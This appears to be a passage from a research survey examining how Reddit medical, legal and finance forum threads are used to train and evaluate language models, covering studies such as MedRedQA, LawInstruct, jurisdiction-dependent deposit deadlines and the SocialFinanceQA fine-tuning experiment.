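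T5 produced some of the forum's typical phrasing even before it was trained on MedRedQA, including the line "I'm not a doctor, I'm a hairstylist". After training, its answers still opened with a disclaimer that it was not a doctor, followed by relevant health advice. The researchers suspect that "I'm not a doctor" often appears near medical questions in the web text used to pretrain T5.

Finding an existing expert answer was also difficult. The best first-stage search put the correct reply among its top 1,000 candidates for only 17% of questions. However, the test treated only one reply per question as correct, so any other suitable answer counted as a failure.

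### Adding medical research to the prompt

Some commenters on r/AskDocs link to articles in PubMed, a database of medical research. Nguyen and colleagues kept about 1,000 of these references from verified professionals and used them to train Llama and Alpaca, two models with 7 billion parameters each. The prompt contained the patient's question and the abstract of the article the professional cited.

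They then tested the models with and without the abstract. Adding it slightly lowered seven of the eight average scores, which covered two measures for the trained and untrained versions of each model. The trained Alpaca model, for example, had a MoverScore of 0.516 with the abstract and 0.518 without it, which is effectively a tie.

The abstracts seemed more helpful when the researchers read the answers. Without an abstract, a model sometimes replied as if it were customer support, gave textbook definitions or described an abnormal lab result as normal. Alpaca was more direct when it had an abstract and seemed less likely to make things up. The team observed this improvement but did not count the errors. Poorly matched abstracts may also have limited the models' performance, since annotators judged only 69 of 100 sampled abstracts relevant.

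The scores can't show whether the evidence helped, because they measure how closely an answer resembles the expert's reply, not whether it is accurate. The highest-scoring answer that the trained Alpaca model wrote with an abstract falsely said there was no conclusive evidence that the Gardasil vaccine can prevent cervical cancer. This also contradicted the expert's reply, which explained that the vaccine's main purpose is to protect against the virus strains that cause that cancer.

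Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a similar problem in *When Metrics Disagree*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 dialogues between doctors and patients, and its scores rose on every measure of word overlap, but GPT-4, acting as judge, slightly preferred the original model. The abstract calls the dialogues authentic, but according to the paper's data description, ChatGPT generated them from a disease database, so the experiment doesn't test real doctors' answers.

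### ChatGPT against the forum's doctors

Ayers and colleagues compared the physicians' replies in their 195 exchanges with answers from ChatGPT. All the questions dated from October 2022. In December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers entered each question into a new session with the GPT-3.5 version. Three members of a team of five licensed health professionals then read each question with both answers, which were in random order and had no names attached. They chose the better answer and rated both for quality and empathy.

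| Measure | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by the evaluator | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Average length | 211 words | 52 words |

The most obvious problem is the difference in length. When the researchers considered only the longer half of the physicians' replies, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter it was 62.0%. But the longest quarter starts at about 62 words, less than a third of ChatGPT's average, so the analysis never compared answers of similar length. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, Mirella Lapata, who studies language processing at Edinburgh, says evaluators may also have been judging style instead of content.

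The published examples support her concern. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer to a question about a head injury, even though they gave the physician's answer a higher average rating for quality (4.67 against 4.33). They rated ChatGPT's answer much higher for empathy. Another question was about a swallowed toothpick. The physician said it had probably reached the intestines and that stomach pain would be a reason to go to an emergency room. ChatGPT said that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer, but James Davenport of the University of Bath, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, considers the physician's statement more accurate.

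Davenport also doubts that the evaluators were blind in practice, because the answers looked so different. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, gives his doubt some support, since evaluators at three levels of experience correctly identified at least 69 of 70 chatbot answers. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators in the r/AskDocs study were also among its authors, and that nobody rated accuracy separately, although evaluators could consider it when judging quality.

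In a letter to the journal, *Machine-Made Empathy?*, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) also objected that the physicians were writing in the style of a social network, while ChatGPT used its standard style. They suggested that asking ChatGPT to respond like a Reddit user might have made the comparison fairer.

These criticisms make the study weak evidence that ChatGPT gives better medical advice than doctors do in a clinic. They matter less to a developer deciding whether to train on r/AskDocs, because MedRedQA contains the same kind of brief replies in a social-network style. If health professionals find more than a quarter of such replies less than acceptable, developers have reason to hesitate before using them as examples of good answers, even if the same doctors might have written better ones with more time.

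### Comparisons with newer models

Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and a separate rating for accuracy. In June 2025 they collected 50 recent r/AskDocs questions, each with its most upvoted physician-tagged reply, and in August they asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same questions. Four medical practitioners rated all 150 answers in ten categories, using a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

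At least 45% of the ratings for the physicians' replies were negative in nine of the ten categories. Over 90% of the ratings were positive for Gemini in nine categories and for GPT-5 in seven. The physicians' replies had a significantly higher share of negative ratings than the models' answers in every category except references, where the results were similar. The physicians' replies did worse on accuracy and safety, so the models' advantage was no longer limited to warmth or length.

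The method still favours full answers, because evaluators had to imagine an ideal expert response first and then rate each category by the most serious flaw they found. A doctor who writes two correct sentences can lose marks for leaving something out. The evaluators were members of the research team and had all trained in Australia. They did not know which model had written an answer, but a terse Reddit reply would have been easy to recognise. Cornelisse and colleagues say they included the replies as examples of public advice, not as a benchmark of physicians' ability.

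*Human vs. artificial intelligence*, by contrast, found that physicians outperformed ChatGPT in counselling about medicines even though their answers were shorter, with a median of 77 words against ChatGPT's 186, so longer answers don't always score higher. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, chatbots scored higher than a group of experts for accuracy and completeness, and gave fewer misleading or potentially harmful answers. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen general questions that they expected chatbots to handle well.

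The model did better in both comparisons on r/AskDocs, including on accuracy in the later one. A developer who fine-tunes a strong model to reproduce MedRedQA's answers may therefore make its advice worse. Banerjee and colleagues saw such a decline with SHP. To test this directly, researchers could train a current model on MedRedQA and ask doctors to compare its answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

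### How accurate are medical forums?

The 50 replies that Cornelisse and colleagues examined are a small sample, and evidence on other medical forums is mixed. In the skin-forum study, dermatologists gave top comments middling marks for accuracy, without considering whether the commenter had a medical credential. *Information Sharing in Neurosurgery Topics Among Pediatric Patients and Loved Ones*, a study of Reddit threads, reports no obvious misinformation and says commenters generally recognised the limits of their knowledge and advised people to check with their own doctors. Those findings are the researchers' impressions from reading the threads, not scores from an independent panel.

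The subject and type of question probably explain part of the difference. A commenter who names a skin condition from a photograph can be clearly wrong, whereas a parent who describes a child's recovery from surgery makes few claims that an expert could mark as false. A forum can therefore look accurate because its users mostly share experiences, but a model trained on its threads might use that material to answer a request for a diagnosis.

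None of these studies isolates the value of verified flair. To measure it, doctors would have to grade tagged and untagged replies to the same questions with the tags hidden. If the tagged replies were much more accurate, a developer would have good reason to prefer MedRedQA's selection rule to one based on votes alone. Errors in such replies differ from the deliberately wrong medical advice discussed in a later section because they are mixed in with sincere and often correct answers.

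### ChatDoctor and consultation websites

ChatDoctor, a medical chatbot from 2023, drew on a different source of doctors' answers. According to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*, a review of AI in health care, ChatDoctor's developers started with LLaMA-7B, taught it to follow instructions using 52,000 synthetic examples from Stanford's Alpaca project, and then fine-tuned it on 100,000 conversations between patients and physicians from an online consultation website. Sun and colleagues describe a dataset of the same size and kind, called HealthCareMagic-100k.

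Gupta explains that patients on consultation services of this type send written questions to practitioners who have enrolled with the platform. The enrolment process replaces the moderators' check, and a reply doesn't need a reader's upvote to count as an answer. Because doctors are replying to patients as part of a service, they may also give fuller answers than they would on a public forum.

The doctor still works from a written description and can't examine the patient. Enrolment, like flair, is evidence about the person answering and doesn't establish that a particular answer is correct. An audit of the HealthCareMagic data would need specialists to grade a random sample of answers, recording factual errors separately from tone and completeness. Sun and colleagues hope to use the dataset in future work, but they chose the synthetic dialogues, which they describe as "noise-free", for their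 own experiment.

ChatDoctor's developers supplemented the conversations with medical facts from outside sources such as Wikipedia, which the model accessed through what they called a "knowledge brain".

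## Legal advice threads and the problem of place

Shingles looks the same in Ohio and Ontario, so a doctor on r/AskDocs can often help someone without knowing where they live. Legal advice depends more on location. Rules on deposits, dismissal and custody differ between countries, and within the US they often differ between states or cities. r/legaladvice, the Reddit forum that supplies the threads for several legal training sets, therefore tells askers to say where they are. Those training sets have no separate field for location, so they include it only if somebody typed it into text that the developers kept.

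### The forum and its critics

Vice's *Inside the Reddit Forum Where Panicked People Ask Strangers for Legal Help*, published in August 2018, describes the forum's posting rules. Askers should give specific details, including their city and state, but leave out anything that might identify them, such as photographs, news articles or licence plate numbers. Moderators delete comments that are off-topic or abusive, or that offer illegal advice. The forum had over 460,000 subscribers at the time and had passed two million by 2022.

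People don't need a law licence to answer questions on the forum. One moderator told Vice that about 60% of the 21 moderators were attorneys and others worked in the police or child protection. Moderators recognise some long-standing commenters as "quality contributors". Unlike verified flair on r/AskDocs, this title reflects the moderators' opinion of a person's past answers. Specialists can't check every comment, and the forum carries a disclaimer that comments are not official advice.

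Some published criticism of legal advice on Reddit is blunt. In *20 places on Reddit where attorneys, legal professionals and people with legal questions gather*, the legal industry site Legal.io describes "questionable advice based on extremely limited fact-patterns" and lists r/BadLegalAdvice, a forum that collects poor answers from Reddit and elsewhere. In *Should You Ever Use Reddit for Legal Advice?*, written for the legal publisher FindLaw, Coble compares using Reddit this way to copying a book report from Wikipedia and suggests that people are probably better off talking to a lawyer.

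Deborah Rhode, a Stanford professor of legal ethics, was more sympathetic. She told Vice that people on the forum risk getting unqualified advice, but many would do no better with a licensed attorney half the time, because experience with a particular kind of problem matters more than the credential. Vice also describes a woman who broke a laptop screen by sitting on it. She had offered $2,200, the full cost of the laptop, but the owner wanted her to pay for an upgrade. Commenters told her she owed only the cost of repair or the laptop's depreciated value. She fought the claim in small claims court and paid less than $300.

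These critics give reasons for caution but no error rate, because none of them counted right and wrong answers. The laptop advice also rested on a principle that many legal systems share. Advice about a filing deadline is harder to get right, because a commenter can know one state's rule and still mislead someone in another.

### Sorting problems and teaching answers

Developers have used r/legaladvice to train or test models that classify legal problems by type, and to teach models to give advice. Location matters much less for classifying a problem than for giving advice, since a deposit dispute is a housing problem in every state.

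Li, Bhambhoria and Zhu (2022), in *Parameter-Efficient Legal Domain Adaptation*, built the Legal Advice Reddit dataset to sort legal problems by topic. They took posts from the Pushshift archive and labelled each with its flair, a topic tag. The model uses the title and body to predict one of eleven topics, such as housing, employment or insurance. The dataset contains no replies. The researchers made a similar dataset from Law Stack Exchange, a more formal question-and-answer site, and excluded country tags when they chose its topic labels. That was sensible for sorting by topic, but those tags already recorded which country a question was about.

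Each row in the public preview of Legal Advice Reddit on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, has a date, link, ID, title, body and topic, but no separate field for location. Of the first 17 complete posts, 14 name a US state in the title or body. At least three of those name it only in the title, so a developer who kept just the body would lose it. Of the three posts that name no state, one is from a person whose landlord wants to deduct money from a former roommate's deposit because of a dog. Another complains about an "estate agent" in a "houseshare", which suggests that the asker is British, although Reddit has separate legal forums for several places outside the US.

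The Learned Hands tasks in *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of 162 tests of legal reasoning, also require models to sort problems by category. Law students and lawyers labelled r/legaladvice posts through an online game. According to *KDASO* (2026), they gave repeated yes, no or skip judgments until they reached a consensus. *Thomson* (2026), which describes adapting large models for national use, still tests models on 11,109 of these items in 16 categories, including 4,494 about housing and 134 about immigration.

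*Pile of Law* (2022) describes a 256 GB collection of legal text for pretraining that includes the forum's answers as well as its questions. Each thread becomes a document containing the title, question, topic and top answers. The builders kept only threads with at least one answer that had more than 8 net upvotes, citing "the risk of encoding incorrect legal advice". They stored the creation date, download date and web link beside the text, but not the asker's location. If an asker named their state only in a later comment, it would probably be lost.

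Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pile of Law* states that the builders do not claim that the legal information is accurate. The collection also includes US state laws, and its training portion contains about 21 times as much text from those laws as from r/legaladvice. A model trained on the whole collection would therefore learn from many statutes as well as from strangers' summaries of them.

In *LawInstruct*, Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the forum's answers for supervised fine-tuning. Their collection of 12 million examples includes 192,953 from r/legaladvice. They list a jurisdiction for most of their sources, such as Germany for a set of rental agreements, but list "Unknown" for r/legaladvice.

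Their paper includes a training example from Law Stack Exchange that illustrates the problem. Someone asks, without naming a place, whether politely requesting money from a bank teller counts as robbery. The answer relies on a Missouri appeal and then on Washington state's definition of theft. A careful reader can see the answer's limits because it names both states, but a model trained on it also learns to combine two states' law when a question gives no location.

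Training on LawInstruct raised one model's average LegalBench score by 15 points. Niklaus and colleagues left Rule QA, the task in which models state legal rules in their own words, out of the evaluation because people would have had to grade the answers. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the model would give a tenant the right deadline.

| Dataset | What developers use the threads for | What happens to the asker's location |
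|---|---|---|
| Legal Advice Reddit | Sorting posts into eleven topics | Stays in the title or body if the asker wrote it there |
| Learned Hands | Testing whether models recognise legal issues | Stays in the post if the asker wrote it there |
| Pile of Law | Pretraining on questions with answers | Stays in the text if the asker wrote it there; no field |
| LawInstruct | Fine-tuning models to give answers | "Unknown" for the whole r/legaladvice set |

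The r/legaladvice pairs in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset have no location field either.

### One deposit, three deadlines

Suppose a tenant asks, "I've moved out. How long does my landlord have to return my deposit?" The answer depends on the state.

| State | Law | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Civil Code, section 1950.5(h)(1) | 21 days after the tenant leaves |
| Texas | Property Code, section 92.103 | 30 days after the tenant leaves |
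| New York | General Obligations Law, section 7-108 | 14 days after the tenant leaves |

In the invented thread about the $1,400 deposit, Ash's thirty-day deadline would have been correct in Texas. Cal's unpopular advice would also have been correct there, because a Texas landlord doesn't have to return the money until the tenant has given a forwarding address in writing. The tenant had been waiting seven weeks, which is past the deadline in all three states, so a voter from any of them would have had little reason to object to Ash's claim that the landlord was late. The claim was false in the tenant's own state, where landlords have sixty days.

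Suppose that 100 people ask the question, 50 from California, 30 from Texas and 20 from New York, and each gets a correct reply for their state. A developer then removes every mention of the state and turns the 100 threads into training examples. The training data now contains the same question 100 times with three different answers. The model's average loss on these examples is lowest when its probabilities match the proportions of the answers: 50% for 21 days, 30% for 30 days and 20% for 14 days.

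Even then, the average loss on the number of days is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03.

A million more threads with the same proportions would not reduce this uncertainty, because the missing fact isn't in the input. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it tells everyone "21 days" and is right for 50% of people. If it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, it is right for an expected 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%.

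The model's internal 50% is accurate, but its wording doesn't show it, because the people who wrote the training answers knew which state they were writing about and had no reason to sound unsure. The model learns to write "Your landlord has 21 days" in the same flat tone, and users in California and Texas read the same sentence. The answer they see is therefore miscalibrated, even though no one on the forum made a mistake.

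The harm from a wrong answer also depends on the state. Tenants in Texas who trust a 21-day deadline for returning deposits may accuse their landlords nine days early. Tenants in New York may wait a week longer than they need to, although a landlord there who misses the 14-day deadline has already lost the right to keep any of the deposit.

### What a location field changes

If each training example includes the state, the model can learn three separate rules. The loss on the number of days can then fall to zero, and all 100 people can get the right answer. But if a chatbot user doesn't mention their state, the model is back to the 50-30-20 split, however well the developer labelled the training data.

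The calculation assumed that no location survived, which is too pessimistic for r/legaladvice. If the 17 posts in the preview were typical, 82% of askers would name their state. A model that used this information perfectly and answered "21 days" to everyone else would be right about 91% of the time under the same split of states. Dropping the titles would reduce that to 82% or less. The sample is far too small for a real estimate, but it suggests that the forum's posting rule is valuable and that careless processing can lose some of its benefit.

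A model can also infer location from clues such as "estate agent", "DMV" or the name of a court. That would help with some posts, but the post about the dog and the deposit has no obvious clue.

### Old law, small places and unclear cases

An answer can be for the right place and still be out of date. New York introduced its 14-day deadline in 2019. Before that, landlords had to return deposits within a "reasonable time", so a 2018 reply saying that the state set no fixed number of days would have been right at the time. The posts in Legal Advice Reddit date from 2014 to 2020, and answers collected over the same period would include both the old rule and the new one. Old votes make this worse, since a reply keeps the score it earned under the old law.

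To filter out outdated answers, a developer would need the date of each thread and the date each rule last changed. Pile of Law stores creation dates where the source supplied them, but someone would still have to match those dates to the history of the statutes.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions in 17 areas of law, tests whether models can apply the law as it stood on a given date. Giving a model the current text of an amended law instead of the earlier version lowered its score by about 0.25 points out of 10. Leaving out a law that had since been repealed lowered it by about 0.8 points. Withholding all legal text had a larger effect than either. These averages can hide larger effects on individual questions, such as one where the amendment changed a deadline. The benefit of supplying legal text also favours looking up the statute when someone asks over relying on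 what the model learned from old threads.

A separate problem for small jurisdictions is the shortage of examples. Wyoming has about 0.17% of the US population. If the 192,953 r/legaladvice examples in LawInstruct followed population, about 330 would come from Wyoming, and these would have to cover everything from traffic tickets to wills. Labeling the examples "Wyoming" would not supply rules that none of them discussed.

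*Semantic Specialization of Legal LLMs via Large-Scale Fine-Tuning on Jurisdictional MCQs* (Shao, February 2026) shows how much local material a developer may need. Shao fine-tuned Breeze-7B, a Mandarin model, on multiple-choice questions from Taiwanese legal exams and study materials, then tested it on the 2023 Taiwanese bar exam.

| Test | Before training | After 5,000 questions | After 70,000 questions |
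|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese bar exam (300 questions) | 48.6% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Taiwanese law benchmark (472 questions) | 40.7% | 40.1% | 48.6% |
| MMLU, in English (15,908 questions) | 56.0% | 56.2% | 51.5% |

The bar exam gain is only about eight more correct answers, so it could be chance. The gain on the larger law benchmark is more convincing. Training on 5,000 questions improved neither score. The larger training set also lowered the English score. The training data was exam material with official answers, and a similar number of forum replies would probably teach a model less reliable law.

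Some askers don't know whose law applies to them, and a location field may then give false confidence. In one post in the Legal Advice Reddit preview, a couple in California ask whether a California form to protect their sperm donor will still work if he signs it in New York, where he lives. In another, someone asks about chemical burns their sister got while working at a coffee shop on a military post in Colorado. "Colorado" is the correct location, but the asker also has to deal with military health insurance and a workers' compensation claim. Working remotely for an employer in another state raises similar difficulties. Deciding which law governs the dispute may be the hardest part of the question, and the person filling in the field is poorly placed to do it.

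### Which country do models assume?

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested what models do when a question names no country. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Mandarin Chinese. They gave these to seven models, four American and three Chinese, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. Each model received every prompt three times, once with no added instructions, once with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and once with an instruction to give only its best answer. An annotator labelled each of the 2,520 responses by the country whose rules it used, without knowing which model had written it.

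When told to give a single answer, the models used US rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts. The language of the prompt shifted all seven models' responses in the same direction. With no added instructions, or when told only to be helpful, the models often responded to English prompts by comparing several countries or staying general. They could therefore avoid committing to a country, but were much less likely to do so when told to give one answer.

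This matters for forum data because a typical advice reply commits to one answer. Fine-tuning on thousands of such replies might push a model in the same direction as the single-answer instruction. But Wang and Suresh did no training and can't say where the models' defaults came from, and English web text contains a lot of American material besides Reddit that could also have contributed. The prompts were also bare phrases, and someone describing a real problem would usually give more clues about their location. But the labels treat the US as one place, so an answer that gave a Texan California's deadline would have counted as American.

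The same mistake occurs with tax. Wang and Suresh cite a report in CanadianSME, a small-business publication, that accountants spent part of the 2026 tax season correcting AI-generated guidance that applied US tax rules to Canadians. The report is anecdotal and doesn't show how often this happens, but the mistake is plausible because a question about deducting the cost of a home office may read the same in Toronto and Chicago. In the medical exchange about bleach in an eye, the physician who gave a US Poison Control number made a similar assumption about where the person was.

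### When the model knows the place

Naming the place removes the ambiguity, but the model can still get that place's law wrong. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 r/legaladvice posts from the Learned Hands project. They rewrote each post as a short scenario without clues to its origin, such as the names of particular courts. They then asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to answer each scenario for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and to cite and summarise a relevant law.

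Two lawyers compared the resulting 900 summaries with the laws the models had cited. They found that the rate of false legal information differed significantly between the cities. In a Sydney scenario about what happens to a criminal case if the defendant runs away, the model cited a section of a sentencing law that deals instead with offenders whose parole or community sentence has been revoked. For a deposit question in Los Angeles, a model correctly gave 21 days but cited subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1), which the lawyers marked as a minor error. The rule was at (g)(1) until an amendment renumbered the section, so the model had probably learned the old reference.

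All the scenarios came from a mostly American forum, and some may have fitted US law better than English or Australian law even after rewriting. The models tested are also two years old, so the study is better evidence that accuracy can vary by place than of how much it varies now.

Curran and colleagues also asked each question ten times and found that false information was much less common when a model kept giving the same answer. A developer could therefore flag questions on which the answers vary. This wouldn't catch the deposit error, because a model that consistently applied California's rule could give a tenant in Texas the answer "21 days" every time.

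Models may also mix two legal systems in one answer. *CrossLex* (2026) describes a benchmark designed to detect this. It covers 55 legal issues that arise in China, California and Germany, with each place's rule recorded separately. The wrong options include answers that confuse the jurisdictions or swap their rules, so a model that only recognises the general topic should fail. An accuracy score alone would not distinguish mixing up jurisdictions from not knowing the law.

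### Asking before answering

The simplest remedy is to ask which state the tenant lives in, as Bea did in the deposit thread. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, built a system that does this every time. The user selects a location, and the system then asks about other missing facts before giving its analysis. In the example with 100 tenants, selecting a location would be enough to identify which of the three deadlines applies to each tenant, and it would take each user a few seconds.

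General models are less thorough. *DLawBench* (2026) tests them in simulated legal consultations, where they have to draw out a client's facts over several turns. On its Chinese-law cases, GPT-5.5 ranked first overall and scored 0.90 out of 1 for covering the relevant facts, but 0.64 for its questioning. The next eight models scored between 0.39 and 0.61 on questioning. The benchmark doesn't report separately on whether the models asked where the client lived.

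Training on forum votes could make this worse, because the votes in the Stanford dataset favour definitive answers. A reward model trained on them may penalise "Which state are you in?" even when every useful answer depends on the reply. A developer could avoid this by pairing a question that lacks a location with two responses, one that asks for the location and one that guesses it, and labelling the one that asks as better regardless of votes.

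## Financial threads: the SocialFinanceQA experiment

The deadline for returning a tenant's deposit depends on which state she lives in, but whether she should put her savings into shares also depends on her age, income, debts and willingness to risk a loss. For *LLMs Cannot (Yet) Match the Specificity and Simplicity of Online Finance Communities*, Kahl, Buz and colleagues (2024) built a preference dataset called SocialFinanceQA from finance forums and used it to train four language models. The models learned to write shorter, plainer answers, but nobody checked whether the advice in them was correct.

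### From 82 million comments to 53,561 pairs

The team started with 7.4 million posts and 82 million comments from 15 finance-related subreddits, dating from January 2008 to December 2022. They kept posts that asked a question and had at least three comments. Posts also needed a minimum score, but it is unclear what that was, because the paper's text describes a cutoff at the top tenth of each forum, with a minimum of 3, while the formula in its table never gives a cutoff above 3.

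Each entry pairs two direct replies to the same post. The preferred reply had to score at least 10 points more than the rejected one, and the rejected one could score at most 3. A gap that wide makes it unlikely that one or two stray votes decided which reply was preferred, but a rejected reply may have scored low because hardly anyone saw it.

Kahl and colleagues describe no rule about posting time. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, by contrast, keeps a pair only if the later comment scored higher. If the tenant had posted her deposit question in r/personalfinance, Ash's reply (212 votes) could therefore have become the preferred answer and Cal's (2 votes, posted a day later) the rejected one. Ash's reply could not have been paired with Bea's, which asked what state the tenant was in, because Bea's scored 40, far above the limit for a rejected reply.

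These rules produced 61,610 pairs. A classifier for offensive language flagged 5% of the preferred replies overall, 3% in r/personalfinance and 36% in r/wallstreetbets, a forum devoted to risky trades and jokes about them. The team removed the pairs containing these replies, a few more that a second classifier caught, and any that were too long for their hardware, which left 53,561 pairs. The classifiers screened only the language of the replies, so a polite suggestion to borrow money and buy a single stock would have passed.

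r/personalfinance supplies 62% of the final set, r/investing 10% and r/wallstreetbets 3%. The filters don't use any professional credential, so a financial planner's reply counts the same as anyone else's. Place and date matter here too. One of the main topics in r/personalfinance is the 401(k), a US workplace retirement account that is no use to an asker in Leeds. The most an employee could pay into one was $15,500 in 2008 and $20,500 in 2022, so a correct reply from the start of the archive was wrong by the end.

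### What training changed

All four models had about 7 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Mistral were pretrained models, and Llama-2-Chat and Zephyr were versions of them already trained to follow instructions. Kahl and colleagues used 52,061 entries to fine-tune each model, first on the preferred replies (SFT) and then on the pairs (DPO). They also tried DPO alone on the two instruction-tuned models.

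The researchers saved memory by using QLoRA, which compresses a model, freezes it and trains a small set of added parameters. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) notes that LoRA, the technique behind QLoRA, is better suited to changing style than to learning facts. QLoRA was therefore better suited to teaching models to write like Reddit users than to teaching them finance.

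The team scored answers from 1 to 5 on relevance, specificity, simplicity, helpfulness and objectivity, for a maximum of 25. Google's Gemini Pro scored the test answers, and four of the researchers scored a sample of 800 without knowing which source had produced each one. These are some of the human scores:

| Source of answer | Relevance | Specificity | Simplicity | Helpfulness | Objectivity | Total |
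|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 2.08 | 1.60 | 2.18 | 2.12 | 1.78 | 9.76 |
| Llama-2 after SFT and DPO | 4.08 | 4.00 | 4.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 19.46 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.56 | 2.98 | 2.92 | 4.52 | 4.70 | 19.68 |
| Llama-2-Chat after SFT | 3.74 | 3.70 | 4.46 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 18.90 |
| Zephyr | 4.60 | 3.42 | 3.34 | 4.66 | 4.72 | 20.74 |
| Zephyr after DPO alone | 4.46 | 4.16 | 4.02 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 21.12 |
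| Preferred Reddit reply | 4.72 | 4.10 | 4.34 | 4.32 | 3.72 | 21.20 |
| Rejected Reddit reply | 4.06 | 3.58 | 4.28 | 3.82 | 3.42 | 19.16 |

Llama-2's score doubled, but from a very low baseline. The untuned model responded to a question about index funds with a long string of further questions about student loans, holidays and salary negotiations. SFT alone raised its total score to 18.72, so most of the gain came from learning to answer at all. Llama-2-Chat scored 19.68 without any training on SocialFinanceQA.

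The Llama-2-Chat result is more useful for a developer who already has a working assistant. After SFT, the model's answers shrank from about 24 sentences to 3. They became simpler and more specific, but their scores fell by more than a point on objectivity and by nearly a point each on relevance and helpfulness. The total score fell slightly.

Zephyr did best with DPO alone. Its answers became about half as long, and its total score nearly matched that of the preferred Reddit replies. This fits Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, which suggested that imitating forum replies does more damage than learning from comparisons between them. But the evidence is thin, because DPO alone barely changed Llama-2-Chat and the team stopped DPO training early to save money.

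The two Reddit rows compare replies labelled preferred with replies labelled rejected. The preferred replies had beaten the rejected ones by at least 10 votes, but the raters scored the two groups only 2 points apart out of 25, and almost the same on simplicity.

### The case for forum answers

Kahl and colleagues argue that forum replies have qualities that chatbots lacked. Llama-2-Chat tended to answer a narrow question with an introduction, a numbered overview of the subject and a conclusion. Its answers required about an eleventh-grade reading level, while the preferred Reddit replies required a level between sixth and seventh grade. Someone worried about a credit card bill may well prefer a short, clear answer. The researchers accept that other datasets may improve overall quality more, but say that a developer may care more about particular traits.

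A later experiment gives them some support. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, wrote the same financial recommendation in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online forum, and showed the versions to 285 US adults. Participants rated the forum style higher than the AI style for clarity, reasoning and fit. They also thought it less likely to mislead or cause financial harm, but rated it lower for acknowledging risk. When they ranked all three versions, 47% put the planner's style first, 29% the forum's and 24% the AI's. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

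The forum style reads better, at least in some respects. But it also made people less worried about advice that was the same in substance, which is a drawback when the advice is bad. Similarly, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) reports that participants trusted an AI adviser with an extroverted personality more than a conscientious one, even though the extroverted one gave worse advice.

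Part of the gain in specificity comes from how the team defined the word. They instructed the rater to reward concise answers that match the scope of the question and to strongly penalise any unnecessary information. A model that cuts its answers from 24 sentences to 3 will usually score higher on that scale, but the scale doesn't measure whether the answers fit the person asking.

### Simple answers with wrong facts

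The paper's stated goal is to help models give "accurate, personalized insights into financial markets", but none of its five criteria measures accuracy. Relevance comes closest because it requires a suitable response, but its instructions penalise jokes, anecdotes and digressions without mentioning errors.

The paper prints every model's answer to one test question. The asker wanted to know whether an S&P 500 index fund, which holds shares in about 500 large US companies, was diversified enough to be an entire portfolio. The preferred Reddit reply suggested a fund covering the whole US or world market. The rejected reply advised finding a mutual fund with a long record of beating the market. Voters chose the sounder advice here, but several of the trained models got basic facts wrong in their answers.

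| Model | What its answer said | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 after SFT and DPO | The fund covers all US stocks and some bonds | It holds large companies only, and no bonds |
| Llama-2-Chat after SFT and DPO | Past performance is highly indicative of future results | Past returns are a poor guide to future ones |
| Zephyr after SFT | A Vanguard total US market fund adds international exposure | The fund holds US companies |
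| Zephyr after SFT and DPO | The S&P 500 is about half of the US market by value | It is about 80% |

Before the Reddit training, Llama-2-Chat correctly said that the index contains no bonds and few foreign companies. Afterward, it told the asker to "absolutely do this". The version trained with DPO alone also made a mistake, saying that investors are locked into the fund once they buy it. One question isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but a rater following the instructions could give the answer about bonds full marks for simplicity.

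The human scores have other weaknesses. The raters were the paper's authors, and a three-sentence reply is easy to tell from a numbered essay even without a source label. The 800 answers came from 16 sources, an average of 50 each. The team reports 4,000 scores, or one per answer on each criterion, so the data can't show whether two raters would have agreed.

### What has been found since

These results are for small models released in 2023. The paper also reports scores for two stronger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4o as the judge. The team fine-tuned only GPT-4o-mini, whose total fell from 19.67 to 12.51 after SFT. Its relevance score halved, and even its simplicity score fell. A model judge may give chatbot prose higher scores (Gemini Pro also scored the Reddit replies well below what the human raters gave them), so the true drop may be smaller. Still, imitating forum replies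 can harm a good assistant more than a model that can't yet answer a question.

Assistants have also become much better at this kind of advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 US adults to write requests for help with spending, saving and investing, then simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's answers. Nearly everyone in the simulation saved more than $10,000 by age 30 and held diversified stock funds, reducing their allocation to stocks after 45. This is closer to standard economic theory than what most respondents were actually doing.

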